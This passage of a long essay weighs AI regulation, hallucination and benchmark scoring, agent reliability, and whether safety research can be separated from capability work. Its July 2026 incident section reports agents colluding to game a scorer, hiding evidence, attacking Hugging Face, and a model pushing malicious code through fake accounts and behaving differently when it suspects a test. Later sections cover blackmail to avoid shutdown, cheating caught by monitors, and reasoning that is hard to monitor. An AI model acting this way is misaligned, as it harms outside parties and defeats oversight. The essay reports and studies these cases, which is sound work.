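Government engineers at Farnborough put a Comet's cabin in a tank of water and repeatedly changed the pressure to imitate flights. The cabin burst after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, because repeated pressure had fatigued the metal and cracks had grown from the corners of openings. De Havilland, the manufacturer, had also tested a section of cabin, which lasted many times longer than the aircraft that crashed. But engineers had earlier stretched that section at twice the normal pressure, which happened to strengthen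 the metal where it would otherwise have cracked. The company had tested honestly but got the wrong answer, and real flights exposed the mistake.

Builders of AI can fairly cite the Comet as an example of learning from failure, along with the Hugging Face break-in, from which OpenAI learned a good deal about its agents with little harm done. But in aviation, much of the improvement in safety came from regulation. After the second crash, the British government withdrew the Comet's permission to fly. A government laboratory found the cause, and a public inquiry published the findings, so rival manufacturers learned from them too. In the United States, aviation leaders had asked for federal safety rules in the 1920s because they thought commercial flying could not reach its potential without them. The resulting Air Commerce Act of 1926 introduced licences for pilots and certificates for aircraft.

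The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when this system weakens. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a flight-control program acted on false sensor readings. The US regulator had delegated much of the aircraft's certification to Boeing itself. Government oversight doesn't guarantee safety, but in this case it failed because the regulator relied too heavily on the builder.

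Learning from accidents also works only if the accidents are small enough. Each Comet carried a few dozen people, and the authorities could ground the other Comets after a crash. Copies of one model can run on millions of computers and fail in the same way at once, and if the developer has published the weights, nobody can recall them. A developer can limit the damage by releasing in stages. If the agent with the one-in-a-million fault first did a million tasks for a small group, there would be a 63% chance of seeing the fault before everyone else got the agent. Releasing in stages preserves most of what people learn from deployment, but developers have to be willing to go a little more slowly. It does not help with a fault that could kill everyone the first time it occurs.

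### Officials choose badly, and rules can concentrate power

Andreessen's manifesto draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that no central authority can gather the knowledge scattered among millions of buyers and sellers. An official who had to choose between neural networks and symbolic AI in 2012 could easily have backed the wrong one. Safety officials also have an incentive to be too cautious, because the public blames them for accidents they allowed but seldom for cures that arrived late.

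Matthew Petti, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason in September 2026, thinks the safety movement makes AI less safe. He argues that rules meant to keep dangerous technology out of the wrong hands would leave an unaccountable monopoly in control of it, and that a ban on uncontrolled research would keep the public from understanding AI and from getting the tools to defend itself against harmful uses. He points out that even in the happy ending of *AI 2027*, a pair of scenarios by Lifland's group, the US government puts all the AI labs under presidential control, and a benevolent AI later runs a world government.

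Bostrom lists more ways a pause could go wrong. An exemption for national security could move AI development into the military, with less openness and more emphasis on destructive uses. Work could shift to less scrupulous developers or continue in secret. Enforcing a worldwide ban could require a powerful system of control, and a temporary ban could become permanent. He sees fewer of these dangers when a leading company uses up its own lead by pausing, because such a pause needs no regulator and is less likely to become permanent. He gives no probabilities, so his list is a reason to design a pause carefully, not proof that every pause would fail.

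Supporters of open models would spread the technology instead. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. Independent researchers can inspect it, small companies can build on it without permission, and defenders can use it to find security flaws in their software. No single company or government can switch it off. Akshay Krishnaswamy, chief architect at the software company Palantir, told Mills that open models were one way to scale AI safely.

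The same freedom helps attackers, who can remove a model's safeguards with a little extra training. Whether openness makes people safer depends on whether it helps defenders or attackers more, which probably differs by field. A software company can release a fix within days of learning about a security flaw, but a society can't vaccinate everyone against a new pathogen that quickly. So it would be reasonable to publish a model that is good at finding software bugs and withhold one that is good at designing viruses.

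Petti's warning about monopoly is a good objection to licensing schemes that only giant companies could afford to comply with. It is a weaker objection to regulation in general, because the cost of training has already concentrated power, and companies are becoming more secretive about their models without any law requiring it. Rules can also exempt small developers, as the 2023 open letter would have done by pausing only systems more powerful than GPT-4. Hayek's argument is sound against governments that pick winners, but it doesn't show that governments can't demand results, because officials can regulate a technology without choosing one. They can require a developer to show that its agent stays inside its test environment and let the developer decide how, much as they can limit a car's emissions without designing the engine.

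### The US administration's position in 2026

Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September 2026, and President Trump rejected the idea the next day. According to ABC13 Houston's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), Trump said there could be "guardrails", but he blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" and said that whoever wins AI wins. David Sacks, who co-chairs the White House's advisory council on science and technology, told the company heads that if they didn't want superintelligence, they could agree not to build it. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, summarises the position as favouring minimal regulation to keep America ahead of China and dismissing the companies' fears as overblown or self-serving.

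On 29 September Trump promised never to "stifle" AI. He said that the developers had agreed to regulate themselves, and that the Justice Department and the FBI already regulated AI "automatically". The same day he signed a voluntary accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Its formal name is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Each company is to set up strong internal controls, have an independent auditor assess whether they work, and form a board committee to study the auditor's reports. The text allows for these steps to be made law later.

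The administration accepts more of the safety case than Trump's speeches suggest, since outside auditors are close to what Amodei asked for. But Trump called the accord "morally binding", and a moral obligation doesn't give anyone the right to sue or let a regulator stop a release. The Justice Department and the FBI mostly act after somebody has broken a law, whereas aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft before it crashes.

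The Trump administration promotes data centres despite opposition from both parties in many towns, and Trump treats AI as a race with no second place. People who distrust officials' judgement about which technologies to restrain have the same reason to distrust their judgement about which to promote.

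## Whether greater capability brings truthfulness and reliability by itself

If AI models become trustworthy simply by becoming more capable, nobody needs to redirect research, because hallucinations and runaway agents will disappear as developers build stronger models. A stronger model solved the coffee bean riddle, which is a small example in favour of this view. Marcus argues that such errors persist as models are scaled up. Both views are partly right, because truthfulness, reliability and controllability haven't improved together.

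### Why language models hallucinate

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, as his birthday is in the autumn. The four researchers, three of whom work at OpenAI, trace such answers to both stages of training.

Their argument about pre-training compares producing true statements with recognising them. Mix true statements with an equal number of random false ones, and sort them by calling a statement true whenever the model gives it a high enough probability. A model that had learned which statements are true would sort them well. A model that sorts them badly will also produce falsehoods, and roughly

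$$\text{share of false output} \ge 2 \times \text{share of statements sorted wrongly}$$

The exact version subtracts two terms. One is small when a question has many possible wrong answers, and the other is small when the model is well calibrated, as models usually are after pre-training.

Models have trouble telling true birthdays from false ones because birthdays follow no pattern. A model can't work out the date from a person's name, so it must have seen the date in its training data. To estimate how many such facts a model is missing, Kalai and colleagues count the facts that appear exactly once in the data, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. Similarly, a naturalist who has seen many species only once has probably missed many others. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a newly pre-trained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models seldom get Einstein's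 birthday wrong because it appears many times in the data.

Greater capability removes some errors. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in ten separate trials, while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spells the word out letter by letter and reliably finds one. But reasoning can't supply a birthday that wasn't in the model's training data. The model can look the date up if somebody has published it; otherwise, the only truthful answer is "I don't know".

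Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable, because a model can always answer "I don't know". A program that used a database and a calculator, and gave that answer to everything else, would never hallucinate. Pre-training doesn't produce such a program because it rewards a model for matching its training text, but post-training could bring a model closer to one.

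The theory's definition of truth is narrow, at least in its earlier form. *Innovation* (2026) explains that in Kalai and Vempala's 2024 framework, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it produces statements absent from Wikipedia. The 2025 paper assumes training data without errors, and its authors expect the many errors in real data to make hallucination worse.

### Why tests reward guessing

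Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score. Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 questions out of 100. One says "I don't know" to the other 30. The other guesses, gets 6 right and makes 24 false statements. The guesser scores 76 and the other model 70, so a developer who picks the higher score picks the less truthful model. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave some.

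They propose a penalty for wrong answers that depends on a stated confidence threshold $t$. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. A model whose answer has a probability $p$ of being right can then expect

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points from answering. This is above zero exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. With $t = 0$ a wrong answer costs nothing, and even a wild guess beats abstaining. The table shows how the penalty changes the best choice for a model that is 60% sure:

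| Confidence threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score from answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | "I don't know" |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 | "I don't know" |

(The paper prints a cost of 2 for the 75% threshold, which looks like a slip, since the formula gives 3.)

Kalai and colleagues want the threshold written into the instructions of the main tests that companies compete on. Adding another specialised hallucination test would achieve less, because a model that abstained would still score worse on all the others. Their remedy requires a change in what developers reward, but no new kind of model and no slowdown. If the account is right, a company could scale up its models for years under the old scoring and still get models that present guesses as fact.

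The account is convenient for OpenAI, since it puts part of the blame on other people's tests. The company's related claim that GPT-5 was better calibrated has a little outside support. Princeton HAL, a university project that evaluates agents, reported in September 2025 in *Latest updates and insights from the HAL community on Twitter* that GPT-5 guessed less than OpenAI's older o3 on a set of web-search tasks and was right more often when it did answer. This is only one benchmark, and it can't show whether a change in scoring caused the improvement.

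### Knowing more and guessing less

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that scores abstentions differently from wrong answers. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a model gains by answering whenever it is more than 50% sure. The test also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of questions a model answers wrongly among those it doesn't answer correctly.

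In spring 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro led with a net score of 33, ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 with 26 and GPT-5.5 with 20, according to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*. GPT-5.5 knew the most, with 57% of its answers right, but it also admitted ignorance less often than its rivals. The current leader on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is Claude Fable 5.2, with a net score of 67 and 79% right. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so the scores of the two versions aren't directly comparable, but the new version is harder and the rise is therefore real. The published scores imply roughly these results per 100 questions:

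| | GPT-5.5, original test | Claude Fable 5.2, harder test |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 57 | 79 |
| Wrong | 37 | 12 |
| Partly answered or not answered | 6 | 9 |
| Hallucination rate | 86% | 57% |

Most of the fall in wrong answers comes from greater knowledge. When Fable 5.2 lacks the knowledge to answer a question, it still gives a wrong answer more than half the time.

By contrast, two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have a hallucination rate of only 4%. At that rate, Fable 5.2 would have given fewer than one wrong answer per 100 questions. LFM3-1.7B, whose name suggests it has only 1.7 billion parameters, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. A low rate therefore doesn't require much capability. It also isn't worth much by itself, because a model that refused every question would have a rate of zero and be useless. To be both truthful and useful, a model needs knowledge and the restraint to decline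 questions it can't answer. So far, knowledge has followed capability much more closely than restraint has.

How often a model should decline to answer depends on how harmful its mistakes would be. If each wrong answer lost 9 points, as it might in medicine, Fable 5.2 would score about −29, lower than a model that always said "I don't know". This comparison is a little unfair, because Fable 5.2 might have answered fewer questions if its instructions had stated the higher penalty. Kalai and colleagues want instructions to state the penalty for this reason.

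### Agents that succeed only sometimes

An agent can have all the knowledge a task needs and still do it well one time and badly the next. Rabanser and colleagues measured this inconsistency in 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They tested the models on GAIA, a set of 165 assistant tasks that involve web browsing and handling files, and on 26 of the 50 tasks in τ-bench, which simulates airline customer service work such as changing bookings and paying refunds. They excluded the other 24 because an earlier study had found errors in them.

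Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail a fifth of the time, changed the format of the data and asked the agent afterwards how confident it was. A language model checked the records for broken rules, such as refunds of the wrong amount. Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability rose only a little, with a moderate gain on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA.

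| Property | Change in recent models |
|---|---|
| Calibration | Clearly better |
| Keeping to the rules | Far fewer violations, though wrong charges and refunds remain common among them |
| Coping with tool failures | High for most models |
| Coping with reworded instructions | Modestly better, with large differences between models |
| Higher confidence in successes than in failures | Generally better on τ-bench, flat or worse on GAIA |
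| Same result on repeated runs | Low for all models, with little improvement |

The last row matters a great deal to anyone who wants to use an agent. Suppose two agents are both 60% accurate. The first always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks, while the second has a 60% chance on every task. In five attempts, the second completes 99% of tasks at least once but only 8% of them every time. A company can give the first agent the work it always gets right and leave the rest to people, but it can't do this with the second. The first agent's consistency score is 1, and the second's is 0.04.

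Good calibration wouldn't solve the problem with the second agent. The agent could be perfectly calibrated while reporting 60% confidence every time, but nobody could tell from this which results to check.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways to solve a task and so varies more from run to run. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than others, but their reliability still improved more slowly than their accuracy.

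Defenders of scaling can object that an agent that always succeeds is automatically consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect accuracy but reply that current agents are far from it, and that researchers keep designing harder tests. The objection still has some force, because raising the success rate on any one task from 60% to 99% raises the consistency score from 0.04 to 0.96. Enough capability does eventually bring consistency on a given task, but people give stronger agents harder work, where success is uncertain again. Agents kept on last year's tasks might be quite dependable by now, but very few companies want to limit them to those tasks.

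The study used only two benchmarks, with one software setup for each. Random word choice was turned off where possible, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent than those tested. The newest models tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, came out before the rapid progress that Amodei describes from about the summer of 2026. The results are therefore strong evidence that two years of capability gains did little to improve consistency, but weaker evidence about the best models available in December.

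### Long tasks and error correction

Small error rates add up over long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and errors at different steps are independent, its chance of completing 100 steps without an error is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 37\%$$

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of completing a 1,000-step task without an error is about 1 in 23,000. To complete 90% of its 100-step tasks, it would have to get about 99.9% of steps right. Real errors probably cluster in the difficult tasks, so more of the easy ones would be free of errors than this calculation suggests.

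The calculation also assumes that one error ruins the task, and this is where error correction helps. Suppose the agent checks each step and repeats it whenever it notices a mistake. With the same 99% success rate per attempt, its chance of finishing 100 steps depends on how many of the mistakes it notices:

| Share of errors noticed | Chance of 100 correct steps |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| 50% | 60% |
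| 90% | 90% |
| 99% | 99% |

Lean did this checking for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. If each of the proof's 17 million lines had even a one-in-a-million chance of containing an unnoticed error, the chance of a flawless proof would have been about 1 in 24 million.

Without a checker like Lean, an agent has to notice its own mistakes. But Rabanser and colleagues found that on GAIA, newer agents' confidence was no better than older agents' at separating successes from failures. Repeating a step doesn't help if the agent makes the same mistake each time, and it can't undo a payment or the Replit assistant's deletion of a database. Actions like these need to be checked beforehand by a person or by software that can block them.

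Rabanser and colleagues argue that how reliable an agent must be depends on how much it does alone. Coding assistants spread widely despite their faults because programmers reviewed the output. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a good assistant but unacceptable without supervision. For comparison, the target under American aviation rules is at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

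### The incidents of July 2026

A more capable agent understands instructions better, so it might be easier to control. The falling number of rule violations on τ-bench supports this. Two incidents in July 2026 involving some of the strongest models of the time are evidence against it.

In the first, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives their findings, which Greenblatt (2026) summarised in a post with the same title. About 1,200 agents were supposed to be working separately on a cybersecurity test. They used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat, and about 700 of them joined the attack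 on Hugging Face. The most common motive in their written reasoning was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They wrongly expected the scorer to fail them for obvious cheating, and many tried to hide the evidence, but they rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

These agents pursued a good score with the skill and persistence that customers want from an agent, so they did not fail for lack of ability. The investigators called the main model "highly-persistent internal model". A weaker model with the same aims would probably have given up. This supports Amodei's view that the same misalignment does more damage in a more capable system. He adds that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

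The investigation covered little beyond 7 to 13 July, and it did not examine OpenAI's safeguards or planned fixes. Greenblatt notes that, according to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May.

The second incident happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government. AISI asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had access to the real internet, and its usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it (AISI, 2026). AISI found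 no real-world harm. Its security team discovered the problem on 28 July after noticing unusual data transfers out of its research systems, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI then recreated the situation in simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), they report that Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. This is evidence against the idea that understanding brings control, because the model could give the right answer and still act against it. The problem was most prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other companies gave similar results.

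AISI found that newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

A hypothetical example shows why the disagreement matters. Suppose a model attacks in 20% of runs when it believes the situation is real, and never when it suspects a test. If an old version suspects a test 10% of the time and a new version 80% of the time, the measured attack rate falls from 18% to 4%, although the new version is no safer in the real world. Suspecting a test can also lead a model to attack, as when Mythos 5 justified attacking its targets on the grounds that they were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to count bad behaviour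 as evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, its safety chief, Saachi Jain, told the press. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the faults included more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. So a newer model can be harder to control than a company is willing to accept, and testing can catch this before release. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The short gap suggests that the faults were fixable, or at least that OpenAI judged the later model good enough.

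### Separating capability from deliberate training

Better factual knowledge and fewer simple errors, such as miscounted letters, are the improvements most likely to have come from greater capability alone. Admitting ignorance seems to need deliberate work, since GPT-5.5 led on knowledge but did badly at admitting what it didn't know, and a tiny model hallucinates less often than Fable 5.2. Control also needs deliberate work, judging by GPT-6.1 and the July incidents.

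Calibration and rule-keeping are harder to classify, because they improved as models got stronger but developers may have trained for them on purpose. Princeton HAL's *Key Findings*, which presents Rabanser and colleagues' results on the web, treats the gains as evidence that deliberate optimisation works, but the paper itself says that nobody outside the companies can confirm this, because the companies don't publish their training methods. Consistency improved little, either because developers haven't aimed at it or because it is harder to achieve.

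A company could test whether scale alone improves truthfulness and reliability by training models of several sizes with the same method and measuring how often each one bluffs, varies between runs or breaks rules. It could also train two models of the same size and reward only one for admitting ignorance. Small models would be enough for a first test, though they might not show how a frontier agent behaves. It would be even easier to repeat Rabanser and colleagues' tests on GPT-6.2, Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, which would show whether the faster progress since the summer has included better consistency.

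Researchers also need to measure the drawbacks of deliberate training. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, warns that improving safety can reduce accuracy and that there is no agreed framework for weighing the two.

The most useful data on incidents like the one at Hugging Face are inside the companies. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants independent investigators to establish whether misbehaviour came from particular training runs that rewarded it, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would remove the cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 would be good candidates for one, because OpenAI knows what it changed between the model it shelved and the one it released.

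## Whether safety research can be separated from capability research

If models learn to admit ignorance and follow their instructions only when developers deliberately train them to, somebody has to pay for that work. A foundation that wants to fund it, or a government that wants companies to do more of it, must be able to distinguish it from capability research. This is hard because many projects make a model both safer and more capable.

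### How human feedback did both

Post-training relies partly on human feedback. Developers show people pairs of answers and ask which is better. They train a second model to predict these choices, then train the language model to write answers that the second model scores highly. Researchers concerned about alignment did much of the early work on this method, because it steers a model towards what people want without anyone writing the goal down. OpenAI later used it to build ChatGPT.

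The same training method can make a model safer or more capable, depending on what raters compare. If a rater prefers a refusal to a reply that helps someone break into a neighbour's wifi, training on that choice makes the model less willing to help intruders. The method also makes the model a better programmer when the rater prefers a sorting program that works to one that crashes. A company that reports progress in "alignment training" could mean either kind of improvement.

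*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) collects arguments about whether alignment research is distinct from capability research. Defenders of the distinction say that alignment concerns which goals a model serves, while capability concerns how well it can pursue them. Critics reply that people prefer smarter answers, so training a model to please them largely means making it smarter. They add that most of these preferences concern tasks like code completion and copy-editing, and call the result "business alignment". Both arguments sound reasonable, but Ren and colleagues concluded that arguments of this kind can't show whether a line of research is distinct from capability work.

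Carlsmith's model of a capability frontier and a safety range offers a way to judge projects that extend both. If a project extends the safety range by three units and the frontier by one, the margin between them grows by two, so the project helps even though it makes AI more capable. Training on human feedback made chatbots safer to use, but it also turned them into products that people would pay for, which attracted money for larger models. It's hard to say whether the margin grew or shrank, because nobody knows how much of that money would have come anyway.

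### Correlating safety with capability

Ren and colleagues tried to measure the overlap. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and put the tests on a common scale. They then found the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most, which statisticians call the first principal component. This combination captured about 71% of the variation between the models, and each model's value on it served as its capability score. Mixtral 8x22B, one of the strongest in the group, scored 4.85, and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

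They then ranked the same models on each safety benchmark and compared this ranking with the ranking by capability. If $d_i$ is the number of places between model $i$'s two ranks, and none of the $n$ models tie, Spearman's correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Identical rankings give 100% and opposite rankings −100%. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, the correlation is 80%. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, so a safety benchmark with a similar figure might as well be another capability test. These were some of the results, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer:

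| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people like | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Hard science questions, used in research on supervising strong AI | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
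| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |

Stronger models knew more about ethics but didn't behave more ethically. Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on tests of moral knowledge tend to rise with capability and scores on tests of behaviour tend not to, though they warn against relying on this pattern without measuring. They count negative correlations as low, because a company couldn't pass off a bigger model as an improvement on those tests. But the correlation of −66.8% between capability and scores on a test of flattery shows that the two are related, with more capable models tending to flatter their users more.

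Whether a benchmark measures safety can depend on the formula used to score it. Calibration error, which compares a model's stated confidence with its actual accuracy, had a correlation of only 20.1% with accuracy. The Brier score, which is also used to measure calibration, averages the squared distance between the stated probability and the truth, and its correlation with accuracy was 95.5%. A model that gives every answer 60% confidence and gets 60% right is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.24. A model that gives every answer 99% confidence and gets 95% right is overconfident, but its Brier score is about 0.05, and lower is better. Ranking models by Brier score would therefore reward accuracy, even when the more accurate model is worse calibrated.

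"Safetywashing" means presenting capability gains as safety gains, whether deliberately or not. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes some questions that can be answered from the accompanying text and others that can't. The answerable questions mostly test reading, and BBQ's makers included them only for comparison. Scores on them have a 76.8% correlation with capability, yet Google DeepMind has reported these scores as a safety measure.

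One limit of the study is that companies with the most compute may also do the most safety training, in which case safety scores would rise with capability even if scaling itself contributed nothing. A property that correlates highly with capability can still be important, but a better score on it is poor evidence of safety work, which matters for funding. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety? (2026)* points out that benchmarks usually reduce performance to a single score and that leaderboards encourage competition for it. If that score follows capability, building a bigger model is the easiest way to raise it.

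The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures are out of date. More recent results fit the pattern: models' accuracy has grown much faster than their tendency to decline questions they can't answer, and agents' consistency across repeated runs has barely improved.

### Safety research by AI agents

A more direct test is to change one model's training and see whether its safety improves while its abilities stay the same. Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported such a test in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), with AI agents doing the research. They had Anthropic's Claude work on ten faults, one at a time, including deception, sycophancy and privacy violations. Claude searched the literature, proposed a method and training data, trained a small open model, tested it and tried again. The researchers barred Claude from copying its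 own behaviour into the small model and excluded methods that damaged the small model's general abilities.

They measured success as the share of the gap to a perfect score that a method closed. A model that starts at 40 out of 100 and reaches 91 has closed 51 of the missing 60 points, or 85%. According to Anthropic, Claude closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. On deception it averaged 85%, while proposals by six experienced safety researchers averaged 20%. The conditions favored Claude, which made more than 150 attempts in one run, while the humans had up to eight hours and couldn't revise their methods after seeing results. Claude's best method was also only 20% better than the best human proposal, a much smaller lead than the averages suggest.

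The best fixes also worked on tests Claude hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. So, at least for these faults, developers can make a model safer without making it more capable or weakening the limited set of abilities the researchers checked. The researchers didn't test whether the fixes would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

The research process is harder to separate from capability work. An agent that can improve a deception score by searching, training and testing could improve a coding score the same way, and Anthropic has published the software that runs this loop. The process is also cheap. In an earlier experiment, Anthropic's agents closed 97% of the gap on one measurable alignment problem in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000.

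These agents need supervision too. A monitor, which was another Claude model, found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts from the August study. The monitor depended on the agents revealing their intentions in their written reasoning, which future models may not do.

The loop works only when there is a score to improve. Much of safety research is deciding which problems deserve months of work, and AI models are still poor at this. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to pick the better of two safety research proposals and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. The researchers had discussed their disagreements before giving final scores, and the test kept only judgements they felt strongly about. The paper estimates that, on the 92 pairs, a human researcher would agree with these choices 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed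 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

With so few pairs, chance could move the model's score by about ten percentage points in either direction. Fable 5 may have been little better than guessing, but it was very probably worse than the humans. One reader of the forum version of *TASTE* objected that the humans seemed to have spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that Fable 5 had apparently done little reasoning and no web searches. More effort might change both results. The humans' preferences could also be wrong, since nobody has carried out all the proposals to see which work.

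If agents are good at raising scores and bad at choosing problems, automation will help most in fields where progress is easy to score. Capability research has hundreds of benchmarks, and a program can check many of the answers. Automation could therefore speed up safety research a great deal and still leave it further behind capability research.

### Do safety researchers need frontier models?

AI companies often say that safety researchers need the strongest models because some faults appear only in them. Amodei made this point by comparing the 2023 models to bacteria. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives the more specific reason that researchers can't learn much about unwritten reasoning from a model that can do very little of it. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI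 has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

This is a good argument for giving safety researchers access to existing frontier models, but a much weaker one for building the next model. During a slowdown, researchers could keep studying Mythos 5.2, and would have longer to do so before a stronger model made some of their results out of date.

Older or smaller models are good enough for many questions, and sometimes better. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigates why Claude models had blackmailed engineers in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Most of its experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, because Anthropic had pre-trained both before it published the scenario. A newer model might have recognised the scenario from its training data.

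The August study also tried its method on a stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. The best solution used slightly over 2,000 training examples. This is encouraging evidence that today's models can help align stronger ones, although these two models were fairly close in ability.

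The August experiments also show how both sides can be partly right. Most of the models studied were small, but the agents that did the research were larger. Capability research produced those agents, and a slowdown that began several years ago would have delayed them.

### Whether a fix carries over to new situations

Safety research on small models or artificial tests is useful only if the results carry over to the situations that matter. Kutasov and colleagues tried several ways of training Sonnet 4 to avoid misconduct. In their tests, the model had a strong goal and could reach it through blackmail, sabotage or framing somebody for a crime.

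| Training data | Amount | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI also explains its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Conversations in which a user has the dilemma and the AI gives advice | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

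Training on the advice conversations worked as well as training on the other data, with about a twenty-eighth as much text, even though the conversations look much less like the tests. It also improved behaviour on separate automated audits, which training on dilemmas similar to the tests did not. Kutasov and colleagues think the advice taught the model why some actions are better than others, and that these reasons apply more widely than examples of good behaviour alone.

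Another method used no examples of the model's own behaviour. It trained the model on stories in which AIs behave admirably and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect. Two models given identical alignment training adopted different values because they had earlier been trained on documents about different specifications.

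If a company trained its model on dilemmas like those in the test, it could truthfully report that the model almost never commits blackmail there, even if the model behaved as badly as before elsewhere. Ren and colleagues' correlations would not reveal this problem. Anthropic got a result close to this when it trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such dilemmas. The model's blackmail rate in the test fell to nearly zero, but in unfamiliar situations it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. A fund that paid for better benchmark scores could end up paying for results like this.

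By December 2026 Anthropic's researchers still hadn't solved the problem. Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The May results are consistent with this, since they came from older models and a handful of tests. Some training carries over, but researchers can't yet reliably predict which training will.

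Knowledge of how training generalises can serve both safety and capability research. A developer who knew why three million tokens of advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of practice could look for a similar way to use less data when teaching a model to program.

### A rule for sorting research

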